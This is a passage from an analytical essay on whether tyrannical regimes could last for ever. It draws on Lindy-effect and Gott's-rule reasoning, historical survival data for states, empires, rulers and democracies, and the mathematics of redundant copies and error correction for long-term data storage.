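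But this effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, and Ord suggests that this is why human lifespans do not show it. A 100-year-old has survived a great deal, but the risk of death rises too steeply in late life for that to help. Demographers also have records of millions of other lives, so one more birthday barely changes their estimate of the general pattern.

Ord's result also requires that hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero be possible, whether or not zero itself is. If the observer is certain that k is above some fixed positive number, the estimate stops falling along the 1/t curve and levels off at that number, and the Lindy effect fades.

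For example, suppose every value of k between 0.1% and 10% is equally credible. The effective hazard is then 1.1% after a hundred years, 0.2% after a thousand and 0.11% after ten thousand. For about the first century, an observer would hardly notice the difference from the case with no minimum, but the minimum reduces the mean duration from infinity to about 47 years.

The speed of the decline also depends on how credence is spread near zero. If every value gets equal credence, c is 1. If credence falls in proportion to k as k approaches zero, c is 2, and if it rises in proportion to 1/√k, c is 0.5. How long an old regime is likely to last therefore depends on how much credence the observer gave, before seeing any survival, to hazards far lower than any we could measure from the historical record.

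### Sorting

The same calculation applies to a population of regimes that differ in strength. Suppose 1,000 regimes begin at the same time. Nine hundred are fragile, with a constant hazard of 5% a year, and 100 are sturdy, with a constant hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Age | Regimes still standing | Share that are sturdy | Average hazard per year | Mean remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 4.5% | 118 years |
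| 50 | 169 | 56% | 2.2% | 572 years |
| 100 | 97 | 94% | 0.4% | 938 years |
| 200 | 82 | 99.95% | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 37 | practically all | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The average hazard falls more than tenfold in the first century because the fragile regimes collapse and leave the sturdy ones, not because any regime becomes safer. This sorting effect might lead a historian who did not know which regimes were sturdy to conclude wrongly that regimes entrench themselves as they age.

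The average hazard also stops falling. By year 200 almost no fragile regimes are left, so the hazard has reached 0.1% and stays there. At that rate, all 82 survivors will eventually fall. Someone who had only the first 200 years of data might extend the steep decline towards zero, when it is about to stop.

Ord points out that a mixed sample of radioactive isotopes shows the Lindy effect, because the less stable ones decay first, but no single isotope does. This is a counterexample to Taleb's suggestion that the effect holds at every level of detail, for each type of car as well as for cars in general. So even if older dictatorships are less likely to fall than younger ones, it doesn't follow that any particular dictatorship becomes less likely to fall as it ages.

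We can't tell from survival times alone whether regimes become stronger with age or the fragile ones fall first, because both can produce exactly the same survival curve. Ord notes that one could distinguish the two by inspecting each object closely or by running repeated experiments on one of them. We can't run repeated experiments on a dictatorship, so we have to inspect regimes closely for particular changes that would make them harder to remove.

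### Robustness that drifts

Taleb's random walk, described earlier, lies between constant hazards and steady strengthening, because a regime's strength changes but has no upward trend.

Suppose a regime starts with a strength of 10. Each year it gains or loses one unit with equal probability, and it falls when its strength reaches zero. About half of such regimes fall within 220 years, but a quarter last 1,000 years, 8% last 10,000 and 2.5% last 100,000. Once a regime is old, its median remaining life is about three times its age. Old regimes really are stronger on average, but only because those whose strength drifted downwards have already fallen. The survivors were lucky, and they are still as likely to lose strength in the next year as to gain it.

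Every regime in this model eventually falls, but with a slight upward tendency, a regime could last forever. If it gains a unit with probability 51% rather than 50%, and loses one with probability 49%, it has a 33% chance of never reaching zero. Someone with a few centuries of records would find it hard to distinguish a 51% chance of gaining strength from a 50% chance.

### Gott's argument from a random visit

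The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same 1/t pattern with an argument that seems to need no knowledge of hazards. In 1969, he visited the Berlin Wall as a tourist, when it was eight years old. There was nothing special about the date of his visit, so he thought it equally likely to fall anywhere in the Wall's lifetime, which gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half. The Wall would last another three times its current age if he was at the start of that half, and another third of its current age if he was at the end. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

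In general, Gott's rule gives something of age t a chance of

1/(1 + Y)

of lasting at least another Y times t. Its chance of doubling its age is 50%, and with 95% confidence it will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long again.

Gott published the rule in *Nature* on 27 May 1993 and has tested it several times since. On the day of publication, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within the 95% range. Gott (2007) describes a second test, on the 313 world leaders in power on the same day. The rule was right for 94% of them, assuming that none stays in office past the age of 100. Gott also cites a 1993 forecast by three mathematicians at Southampton, who used his formula to predict that Britain's Conservatives, then in power for 14 years, would govern for another 4.3 months to 546 years. The party lost power three and a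 half years later.

These results support the idea that age predicts survival much less strongly than they appear to, because almost anything would pass the test. In any large group whose members start at a steady rate, about half of those in existence on a random day are in the first half of their lives, and about 95% are in the middle 95%. Ord shows that age, used as an estimate of remaining life, will be too low half the time and too high half the time, whatever the distribution of lifespans. Gott tried the rule on human beings and found from world actuarial tables that 96% of people would die within his 95% ranges, even though people's hazard rises with age after infancy. So the rule's success with world leaders is no evidence that a leader's risk of losing power falls the longer he has held it.

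### The dispute over Gott's rule

The physicist Caves is Gott's most persistent critic. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he accepts that the rule holds for something in progress whose age is unknown, but it then predicts nothing because there is no age to multiply. Once the age is known, he argues, we should compare the thing with others that have reached the same age, and the rule may fail badly for them. For example, it gives a woman of fifty a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves also imagines a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after thirty minutes, and who wakes to find that twenty have passed. The prisoner has exactly ten minutes left, but Gott's rule gives him only a two-in-three chance of having at least that long.

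Gott's later, Bayesian version of the argument starts with equal credence in every order of magnitude of total duration. It then shifts credence towards shorter durations, because a visitor to something long-lasting is less likely to see it at any particular age. Caves shows that this omits an opposite effect, which is that something long-lasting is more likely to exist when the visitor arrives. The two effects cancel exactly, so the visit rules out durations shorter than the present age and otherwise leaves the visitor's prior beliefs unchanged.

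Gott's rule follows from the corrected calculation only if the visitor starts with a belief equivalent to a hazard of 1/t, and so already assumes that old things are safer. This is decisive for a sceptic about permanence, because a random visit cannot provide evidence that a regime's hazard is falling.

Caves proposed a bet to illustrate the difference. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, Gott would win $2,000 if the dog lived to twice its age and lose $1,000 if it did not. By Gott's rule, he could expect to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined, and in Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) he called the bet biased and said that his rule works for a dog picked at random from the whole list. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six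 dogs had since died and that Caves would have won every bet.

Gott's reply is fair, but it means his argument can't be applied to lasting tyranny. People who worry about lasting tyranny tend to pick out regimes because they have lasted. A regime chosen for its age is like one of the six old dogs, not a dog drawn at random from the list.

Philosophers have defended a more modest version of the rule. One of them, Monton, had called Gott's argument self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), written with Roush, but in a note added in 2005 he said he now thought it mostly right. In 2006 he and Kierland argued in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that Caves had attacked a universal rule that Gott never intended. They read the rule as meant for cases where one has no other information about how long such things last.

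They imagine a visitor to a park who knows nothing about geysers. One geyser has been spouting for minutes and another for years. The visitor would be surprised to see the second stop, but not the first, and so already expects the older geyser to last longer. They support this argument with a result from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If someone is so ignorant that they should make the same numerical forecast whether a geyser has been spouting for a given number of minutes or the same number of years, the only starting belief they can hold is the one Gott uses.

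Monton and Kierland also reply to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who objects that someone without data on durations should collect some before forecasting. They answer that data are sometimes unavailable, and that a forecast may be needed in the meantime.

Their defence works for the geysers, but it is less help with governments, because people know a good deal about them. Caves also accepts the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, but he argues that human institutions have obvious ones. Loyalties and leaders change over about thirty years, or over a human lifetime. Dictatorships are especially exposed to such changes because the dictator will die.

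Broadway running times show that Gott's rule can work even when its justification is poor. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, collected the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. The data did not fit Gott's starting assumption of equal numbers in every order of magnitude, because most runs clustered around a peak of 50 to 100 days. Beyond that peak, the proportion of shows that lasted longer than time t fell roughly as t^(−0.7), excluding a few very long runs. This is close enough to 1/t for Gott's forecasts to work well. The forecasts were poor for very young shows. In one case, the rule gave a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, while the true figure was 78%.

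Broadway shows display the narrow Lindy effect, or something near it, over part of the range of running times. Even in that part, nobody can tell from the running times whether a long run makes a show less likely to close or whether the bad shows close first.

### A regime aged 78

North Korea turned 78 in 2026. If all that anyone knew about it was its age, the median rule would give it an even chance of lasting another 78 years. Its chance of lasting another thousand would be

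78 / (78 + 1,000) = 7.2%.

Laplace's rule, applied to 78 years without a fall, gives almost the same answer, a one in 80 chance of exit in the next year.

This is a high probability for another thousand years of rule, and it depends heavily on the choice of model. Caves suggests two alternatives for established institutions. One is a constant hazard of 1/60 a year, where 60 years is roughly a human lifetime. The other keeps the 60-year scale but lets the hazard fall as the institution ages, with a yearly hazard of 1/√(60 × age). The table applies each assumption to a 78-year-old regime.

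| Assumption | Median further life | Chance of 1,000 more years | Chance of 10,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taleb's random walk, c = 0.5 | 234 years | 27% | 9% |
| Median remaining life equals age, c = 1 | 78 years | 7% | 0.8% |
| Mean remaining life equals age, c = 2 | 32 years | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| Caves's falling hazard | 55 years | 0.2% | about 5 in 100 billion |
| Caves's constant hazard | 42 years | about 6 in 100 million | practically nil |

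Under all five assumptions, the median further life is between about 30 and 240 years, so a century of observation would do little to show which assumption is right. But the highest and lowest chances of lasting a thousand years differ by a factor of nearly five million. Ord warns that the Lindy effect may hold only within a limited range of ages, so it is safer for estimating a median than extreme durations.

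A thousand years is nearly thirteen times the regime's age, so the 7% depends far more on the assumption that the 1/t pattern continues than on the 78 years of survival. It is also of little use for judging the world government that Caplan fears, which would start with no record. By the same rule, on its first anniversary that government would have only a 0.1% chance of lasting another thousand years. Anyone who gives a new world tyranny a better chance than that must be relying on reasons to think it unlike earlier regimes.

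### Why the Lindy effect never yields permanence

Under every assumption in the table, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the probability that the regime lasts forever is zero. This is true even when a Lindy effect gives a 78-year-old regime a fair chance of lasting ten thousand years.

Uncertainty about the hazard also does not, by itself, give a regime any chance of lasting forever. An averaged survival function averages the survival functions that the observer considers possible, so if each of those tends to zero, the average does too. In Ord's example, the unknown k may be arbitrarily close to zero, but it is above zero with probability 1, so the regime is certain to fall.

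An observer can assign permanence a chance above zero only by giving some credence to a hazard of exactly zero, or to one that falls fast enough for its total over all time to be finite. Survival can then raise that credence. Suppose someone gives 99% to Ord's model, with k equally likely to be anything up to 10% a year, and 1% to a hazard of exactly zero. The 1% rises to about 7% after 78 years of survival, to 50% after a thousand years, and to 91% after ten thousand. Ord mentions this in a note as a generalised Lindy effect, in which the chance of lasting for ever increases with age.

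Suppose instead that the observer assigns the 1% probability to the earlier example, in which the regime's hazard starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 1% of its value each year, leaving a 37% chance that it never falls. The observer's probability of permanence then starts at 0.4% and rises to about 2.8% after the regime has survived for 78 years. The regime's record accounts for this sevenfold increase, but the initial 1% has to be based on some account of how a government could keep cutting its own risk at that rate. If the observer had started with a probability of zero, it would stay at zero however long the regime survived.

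## What do records of states and rulers show about risk and age?

Historians can date the beginning and end of several hundred states and many more reigns, enough to estimate how the hazard rate changed as states and rulers aged. The largest samples of states give little support to the idea that old regimes are safer. In some samples the hazard is constant, and in others it rises for about two centuries and then levels off. Researchers have found falling hazards among modern rulers and democracies, but some or all of the decline may be due to sorting, in which the fragile cases end first.

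### States that grow more fragile

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) was the largest survival analysis of premodern states at the time. It covered 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 in MOROS ("mortality of states"), a dataset the team built, and 291 political units from Seshat, a database that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both datasets, the yearly risk of ending rose over roughly the first two centuries and then stayed about the same. The team concluded, as quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), that new states have "some benefit of youth" and gradually lose it.

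*Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a Washington State University press release on the study, reports a similar pattern in Europe, China and the early civilisations of the Americas. The risk for states stops rising, so a few can last far longer than the rest. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, growing about a thousandfold over 65 years, and few people live past 100.

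If this is right, a state's expected remaining life shrinks during its first two centuries and then stays constant. That would rule out a Lindy effect, in which expected remaining life grows with age.

The team has not yet established why states weaken. Its proposed causes include environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and institutions that let an elite extract wealth from everyone else. Droughts and invasions also matter, but the team thinks they often act as triggers and that a state's internal condition determines whether it survives them.

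Some evidence for this comes from outside the two datasets and is described by Kemp, one of the team, in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. The Pueblo crises came in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, roughly two centuries apart on average. This evidence is valuable because it shows change within a society, which lifespans alone cannot show. But it covers only two groups, and Neolithic farmers did not live in states.

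### Empires with a constant hazard

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) had reached a different result. The lifespans of 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 fitted an exponential curve with a mean of about 220 years, which implies a constant hazard of roughly 0.45% a year.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210 years and a standard deviation of 310. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 207 and a standard deviation of 298. Ciliberti tested the fit and found no significant departure from the exponential curve, but he had fitted the curve to the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

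These figures also allow a rough check on the Lindy effect. About 84 of the 168 empires reached the median of 210 years. The rule that gave North Korea a 7% chance of another thousand years assumes that median remaining life equals current age. Under that rule, about 18 of the 84 would have lasted more than a thousand years in total, compared with about six under a constant hazard.

Five states lasted more than 1,000 years. The Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in Iran each lasted about 2,000 years, and the Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire and the Republic of Venice each lasted just over 1,000. The steeper Lindy rule, in which mean remaining life equals age, does better, predicting about four. But it also predicts that only about 15 of the 84 states would survive to age 500, compared with about 32 on Ciliberti's fitted curve.

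An empire can change over its life even if its hazard is constant. Ciliberti measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted more than three centuries typically shrank during the last fifth of their lives. Shorter-lived ones grew to their greatest extent, stayed there and then collapsed without visible warning.

By contrast, Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, mentions an older study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which would imply that the hazard falls with age. The sample is small, and the result is hard to reconcile with the upper limit of about 300 years that Scheffer's co-author Chi Xu reports for Chinese dynasties. A power law should produce an occasional dynasty that lasts much longer.

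Arbesman and Scheffer disagree about young states, although some of the disagreement may come from what they counted. An empire enters the records when it is already large. In Ciliberti's data the average empire began at about two thirds of its maximum size, so the early years in which Scheffer's states were safest may have passed before the empire's official beginning. Arbesman's sample may also be too small to show a moderate rise in hazard. After the first two centuries, both find a roughly constant hazard, and a sceptic about permanence needs only this later period.

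### Missing young states

The early rise in risk may not be real, because young states would look safer than they were if many of them died and left no record. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state which collapsed within a few years may have left too little behind for archaeologists to find. Historians may also class a short-lived state as a revolt or an interlude, as they might the eleven-year English Commonwealth. And researchers mostly sampled Seshat at hundred-year intervals, so a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates could be missing from the data.

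Wand's model has two parts. Every state faces the same constant hazard, λ, and the chance that a state which lasted t years appears in the records is

1 − e^(−μt),

where μ sets how quickly a state becomes hard to miss. The recorded lifespans are then distributed in proportion to

e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−μt)).

To illustrate the effect with made-up values, suppose the real hazard is 0.5% a year at every age and μ is 1% a year. The last column gives the hazard a historian would calculate from the recorded states alone.

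| Age in years | Chance that a state ending at this age is recorded | Apparent hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.45% |
| 400 | 98% | 0.49% |

The apparent hazard climbs for about two centuries and then levels off, although no state has aged at all.

Wand's model fits the MOROS data almost as well as Scheffer's. The recorded lifespans are only about 1.7 times as probable under Scheffer's best-fitting model as under Wand's, which is too small a difference to decide between them. Wand's model did slightly worse on the Seshat data. He presents it as an illustration of a possible bias, not a refutation, and notes that Scheffer's team had acknowledged a bias against poorly documented states.

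The rules for inclusion in MOROS could add to the problem. To count as a state, a polity needed institutions that could work without the ruler's charisma, and it had to rule continuously beyond a single city. Whether a conqueror's realm passed the first test might depend on whether it outlived him.

### What counts as an ending

Kemp dates the end of a state to a significant change in its form, function or sovereignty. This includes a coup that replaces one ruling family with another and Rome's change from republic to empire, as well as the complete collapse of a society. Family rule tends to be short, so dynasties alone might have produced the ageing pattern, but Scheffer's team still found the pattern after excluding them.

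Deciding when a state ended is also difficult. The Byzantine Empire lost much of its territory in the seventh century, lost its capital to crusaders in 1204 and lost it for good to the Ottomans in 1453. The team used both early and late estimates for such cases.

Decisions about which states to include matter most for the oldest states, because there are so few of them. While compiling MOROS, Kemp excluded 30 polities whose dates or status as states were too doubtful. They include Elam and the Venetian Empire, which correspond to two of the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's data. These are the kind of cases one would study to find out whether the hazard falls in extreme old age.

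Studies of civilisations, which are harder to define than states, don't agree either. In *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, Harper found that the risk for civilisations between 3000 BC and AD 1000 rose with age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, which uses a list of Kemp's, gives a constant risk.

These records don't quite measure how long tyranny lasts. If one despot's dynasty overthrows another's, the records show the end of a state, but its subjects may be no freer. The hazard for states could therefore be much higher than the hazard for despotism. A state can also last a long time while its regime changes. Tim Lenton, another of Scheffer's co-authors, says in the Washington State University release that the societies that survived crises and lasted much longer "had to reinvent themselves in the process". If so, the oldest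 states are poor models for a regime whose whole aim is to prevent change.

### Rulers and regimes

For individual rulers, how risk changes with time in power depends on who is in the sample. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood presents joint work with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg on the emperors of China from 221 BC to 1911. Their reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, so the hazard was about 7% a year whether an emperor had just taken the throne or had held it for decades. This is surprising, because the risk of natural death must have risen as emperors aged. If the total risk stayed level, the other dangers presumably fell with time on the throne, either because emperors became more secure or because the insecure ones had already gone.

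An average reign at that rate is about 14 years, so a dynasty that lasted 300 years came through some twenty successions.

*Time and Power in Africa* (Bienen and van de Walle 1989) found that African leaders became less likely to lose power the longer they had held it. How long a leader had already ruled was the best predictor of whether he would fall in a given period, and the characteristics of the leader and the country made little difference. This is much better evidence than Gott's test on world leaders, which almost any set of lifespans would pass.

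The decline in leaders' hazard doesn't settle whether individual leaders grow stronger. The traits that Bienen and van de Walle measured had little influence, so sorting by those traits cannot explain much of the decline, but sorting by something they could not measure, such as the loyalty of a leader's bodyguard, might. No leader's hazard can fall towards zero for long, because every leader eventually dies.

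But a regime can outlive its leader. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) compiles data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime as the group that holds power and the rules it uses to choose leaders, so a dictator's death ends the regime only if his group loses control. About half of the regime changes it records replaced one autocracy with another.

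Autocracies also differ in how long they last. Dominant-party regimes tend to last longest, followed by personal dictatorships and then military regimes. Geddes had earlier attributed this to what each group stands to lose. Officers can return to barracks and keep their careers, whereas members of a ruling party usually do better by staying together. Because military regimes drop out first, these differences are enough to produce a sorting effect.

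For someone who fears endless tyranny, how long a country takes to become a democracy may matter more than how long any one regime lasts. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* estimates this time from simulations of 100,000 regimes, on a scale from −10 for a full autocracy to +10 for a full democracy. The median full autocracy took about 69 years to become a democracy, regardless of how many dictators ruled in that time, and the median full democracy took 244 years to become an autocracy. If the hazard were constant, a 69-year median would mean about a 1% chance of becoming a democracy each year and roughly a one in 23,000 chance of staying autocratic for a millennium. But the model assumes that a country's next score depends only on its present score and not on how long it has been there, so it cannot show whether autocracies entrench themselves with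 age.

*Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in Africa, found that age does matter. In some countries the failure rate was U-shaped. New regimes often failed, those that survived their early years faced a steady risk for a short or long period, and the risk rose again as they lost legitimacy. More than 70% of the countries with this pattern had serious or extreme scores on an index of state fragility. Other countries showed different patterns.

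The early period is often the most dangerous in these modern African records, whereas it looks like the safest in the ancient records. The comparison is loose, since a leader or a regime is not a state. But modern historians rarely overlook a government for lasting only two years, so we would expect this contrast if Wand is right about the missing states.

### Democracies that stop being at risk

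The best-known attempt to separate real strength from luck concerns democracies. Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, distinguishes democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that are still vulnerable and have survived because circumstances were favourable. His model is a survival model with a cure fraction. If a share p of democracies is consolidated and will never fall, and S₀(t) is the survival function of the others, the survival function for the whole group is

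S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t).

Suppose that 40 of 100 new democracies are consolidated and face no risk of collapse, while the other 60 face a constant risk of 5% a year. The average hazard among the surviving democracies is 3% at the start, 1.8% after twenty years, 0.5% after fifty and 0.05% after a hundred, even though no democracy grows stronger with age. The average declines fast enough for its total over all time to be finite, and 40 democracies never collapse.

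Svolik's model separately estimates the probability that a democracy is consolidated and the hazard at each age for democracies that are not. A standard survival model would fit one falling hazard to the whole group. If the average hazard falls while the hazard of the vulnerable democracies stays level, sorting explains the fall. If the vulnerable democracies' own hazard also falls, some of them may be getting stronger.

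Survival times alone can't separate the two explanations, so the model also uses other facts about each country. Svolik found that a country's economic development, its type of executive and the kind of authoritarian rule it had emerged from affected whether its democracy consolidated, but not when a vulnerable democracy fell. That timing depended on economic recessions. He also found that earlier studies had underestimated the risk of early reversals and overestimated the risk of late ones, as one would expect if they had averaged two very different groups.

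In a later paper, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015), Svolik looked for an age at which the risk drops sharply and permanently. He found such a drop for military coups but not for takeovers by elected leaders who then dismantle democracy. A sudden drop is harder to explain by sorting, which usually works gradually, so this is some evidence that democracies do become stronger against coups.

These results are about democracies and might not carry over to tyrannies. They show that a political system's risk can fall a long way, but they cannot show that it falls to zero. A cure fraction is an assumption of the model, and a risk of exactly zero looks the same in the data as one too small to have produced a reversal yet. If 40 consolidated democracies each lasted a century without a reversal, their 4,000 years of combined experience would only show with 95% confidence that the hazard was below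 about 0.075% a year. A democracy with a constant hazard just under that limit would last about 1,300 years on average.

### No precedent for a world government

No state in any of these datasets has ruled the world. The nearest thing to evidence about scale comes from *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities from 3400 BC to 2024. Most of the nearly 700 polities that reached at least 100,000 square kilometres and lasted at least 50 years survived for only a few centuries, and so did the largest. Polities became much bigger after about 500 BC, but they did not last longer.

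That counts against the idea that size alone makes a regime durable. But a world government would have no rivals, unlike even the British Empire. Taagepera, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, calculates that the effective number of separate polities, weighted by area, has fallen from nearly a million to 24 over five thousand years. Extending the trend gives a single world polity around the year 4000. Neither the trend nor any historical sample can show how long such a polity would last.

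Few states have lasted a thousand years, so the records also provide almost no evidence about the hazard beyond that age, which determines whether a state could be permanent. If the hazard stayed at 0.3% a year for the first thousand years and then began to fall steeply, the records would look the same as if it stayed at 0.3% forever.

Within the range historians can observe, the evidence favours the sceptic. The hazard for Scheffer's old states has levelled off, so they face a constant hazard, as Arbesman's empires do, and both are certain to end eventually. At the rate implied by Ciliberti's average, about one empire in 29 would last a thousand years and practically none ten thousand.

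Anyone who fears a permanent tyranny can accept all this and still argue that the hazard was constant because of conditions that may not last. Ciliberti mentions one possible explanation for the constant hazard, the Red Queen effect, in which every state has to keep adapting because its competitors are adapting too, so centuries of experience bring no lasting advantage. That explanation gives no reason to expect a constant hazard for a government without competitors.

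*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of Old World states that gives some idea of how much the absence of rivals might matter. In the model, about 30% of states fall to internal crises, and growing neighbours annex the rest. If the same proportions held for Ciliberti's empires, removing the neighbours would cut the hazard from 0.34% to 0.1% a year, raise the mean lifespan to about a thousand years, and increase the chance of lasting a millennium from 3.5% to 37%.

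That calculation treats the two dangers as independent, but in the model they are not. Larger states have fewer rivals that could successfully invade them, but they are more likely to have an internal crisis, and such a crisis eventually ends every one of the largest empires. The crisis comes when the population has grown so much that there are too few elite positions for everyone who expects one. A state that starts with a small population takes about 500 years to reach that point, whereas its successors, which start with more people, take only about 200. So outgrowing their enemies does not make the model's largest empires last longer. But the model describes agrarian states, and a government that could control population growth or competition for elite positions might not face the same crisis.

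## Can copies and error correction drive the risk of loss towards zero?

The historical records contain no clear case of a state whose yearly risk of ending fell towards zero. Engineers, however, know how to reduce the risk of losing stored information towards zero, by keeping several copies and replacing any that fail. Surprisingly few copies are enough to give the information some chance of lasting forever, as long as nothing can destroy all of them at once. Whether this helps a regime is much less clear, since a government can fall even if its constitution is perfectly preserved.

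### How many copies are enough

Suppose an archive keeps a document at several sites. Each copy has a chance m of disappearing in any given year, whatever happens to the others, and at the end of the year the staff replace missing copies from the survivors. The document disappears for good only if all N copies disappear in the same year. The chance of that is

m^N.

If m is 10%, one copy lasts ten years on average, three copies last 1,000 years and seven last ten million. Most of this gain comes from repairs. If nobody replaced lost copies, the last of the seven would disappear after about 25 years on average. Repairs also have to be prompt. If the staff checked only once a decade, each copy would have a 65% chance of disappearing between checks, and the chance of losing all seven would be 5% a decade instead of one in a million.

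But any fixed number of copies leaves a constant hazard, so the document is still certain to disappear eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong therefore ask how fast the number of copies must grow for the document to have a chance of lasting forever. With N(t) copies in year t, the yearly risks m^N(t) must have a finite sum.

They prove that logarithmic growth can be enough. Let N(t) be the logarithm of t to some base a above 1. Then the risk in year t is

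m^(log_a t) = t^(log_a m) = t^(−ln(1/m)/ln(a)).

The first step holds because both sides have the same logarithm to base a, which is log_a t times log_a m. The result is a hazard that falls as a power of time, and its sum is finite only if the exponent ln(1/m)/ln(a) is greater than 1. That gives the condition

a < 1/m.

A logarithm with a larger base grows more slowly, so this sets a minimum growth rate for the number of copies. That number has to be rounded up because the archive can't hold a fraction of a copy. Rounding up lowers each year's risk to no less than 1/m of its unrounded value, so it doesn't change whether the sum of the yearly risks is finite.

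When m is 10%, the base must be below 10. The natural logarithm, whose base is about 2.718, meets this condition, but a logarithm to base 20 does not. The table shows the number of copies rounded up.

| Year | Copies if N = ln t | Chance of losing all of them that year | Copies if N = log₂₀ t | Chance of losing all of them that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 10 million | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
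| 1 million | 14 | 1 in 100 trillion | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 21 | 1 in 10^21 | 7 | 1 in 10 million |

If the number of copies grows with the natural logarithm of time and never falls below one, the document has a 76% chance of lasting forever. Most of the danger comes in the first two years, when there is only one copy. If the logarithm has base 20 instead, the document has about a 0.15% chance of lasting a thousand years and is certain to disappear eventually. Eventual loss is also certain with base 10, which gives the borderline hazard of 1/t.

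There is no slowest schedule for adding copies that still gives an archive some chance of lasting forever. As Sandberg and Armstrong point out, the archive can always delay its next extra copy by a year. The delay reduces that chance, but not to zero.

### The cost of copying

Sandberg and Armstrong also calculate how much copying their scheme requires, but their formula contains a slip. To find how many copies remain after a year's losses, they multiply the total by m, the share that disappears, instead of 1 − m, the share that remains. They therefore conclude that the required rate of copying falls towards 1/m, so that with m at 10% each surviving copy would have to become ten copies every year. The formula also implies that safer copies need more copying, which can't be right.

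The correct limit is 1/(1 − m), or about 1.11 when m is 10%, so nine survivors have to produce one new copy between them. The correction strengthens their main point that the work stays manageable. In the billionth year, the archive would replace about two of its 21 copies, and it wouldn't need a 22nd for another 300 million years.

Copying achieves even more when the risk to each copy is already falling. Suppose that each copy has a chance k/t of disappearing in year t. A single copy is then certain to disappear. With two independent copies, the chance of losing both in the same year is

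k²/t²,

and these risks have a finite sum. If k is 0.5, the pair has a 64% chance of lasting forever.

Copies and error correction can drive the risk of loss towards zero only if each replacement is as safe as the copy it replaces. If every new copy starts out as fragile as the first one did, the risk of losing both copies stops falling.

When each copy's risk falls more slowly, the archive needs more copies, but a fixed number can still be enough. Suppose each copy's risk falls as 1/√t and the archive replaces lost copies every year. Two copies then give a hazard proportional to 1/t, which makes eventual loss certain, while three give one proportional to 1/t^1.5, which leaves a chance that the archive lasts forever. Sandberg and Armstrong call for a growing number of copies in this case because they measure time by accumulated risk instead of years. As the risk falls, each unit of accumulated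 risk takes more years to build up, so lost copies wait longer to be replaced.

### Being many or being smart

Eubanks considers a simpler schedule, in which the owner of some data adds one hard drive a year. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the chance that the data last forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …,

or about 29%. Nearly all the risk comes early, and data that survive the first five years have a 97% chance of never disappearing. This schedule is far more generous than it has to be. By the billionth year the owner would have a billion drives, when a logarithmic schedule could manage with a little over 30.

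Eubanks calls this strategy "being many" and contrasts it with "being smart", where a single system survives by predicting danger. He illustrates the difference with a game in which a player gains time by acting on safe turns and dies by acting on a deadly one. Suppose every odd-numbered turn looks safe, but the odd multiples of 999 are deadly. A large and varied population loses the members that act on turn 999 but survives through those that happened not to act. A single player has to discover the exception in advance, from evidence outside the pattern it has been following.

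If the single player can rewrite its own rules, it must also predict its own behaviour. Eubanks relates this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Similarly, no general method can tell whether a self-modifying system will eventually drop its rule against self-destruction. Eubanks concludes that both strategies can work but that being many is more robust.

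A world government would be more like the single player. It might have thousands of offices, but if they all followed the same orders, one disastrous order could make them all fail.

### Correcting errors in stored information

So far we have assumed that a copy either survives intact or disappears. Real copies also pick up small errors, and then someone has to work out which version is right. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that digital error correction practically solves this problem. This is the first step in a larger argument that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions or even trillions of years, which requires storing those goals reliably.

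The simplest method is to store each bit (a 0 or a 1) several times and take a majority vote. One estimate for a petabyte of data (about eight million billion bits) uses an error rate for computer memory at which each stored bit has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any given day. It assumes that the system resets every bit to the majority value among its copies once a day.

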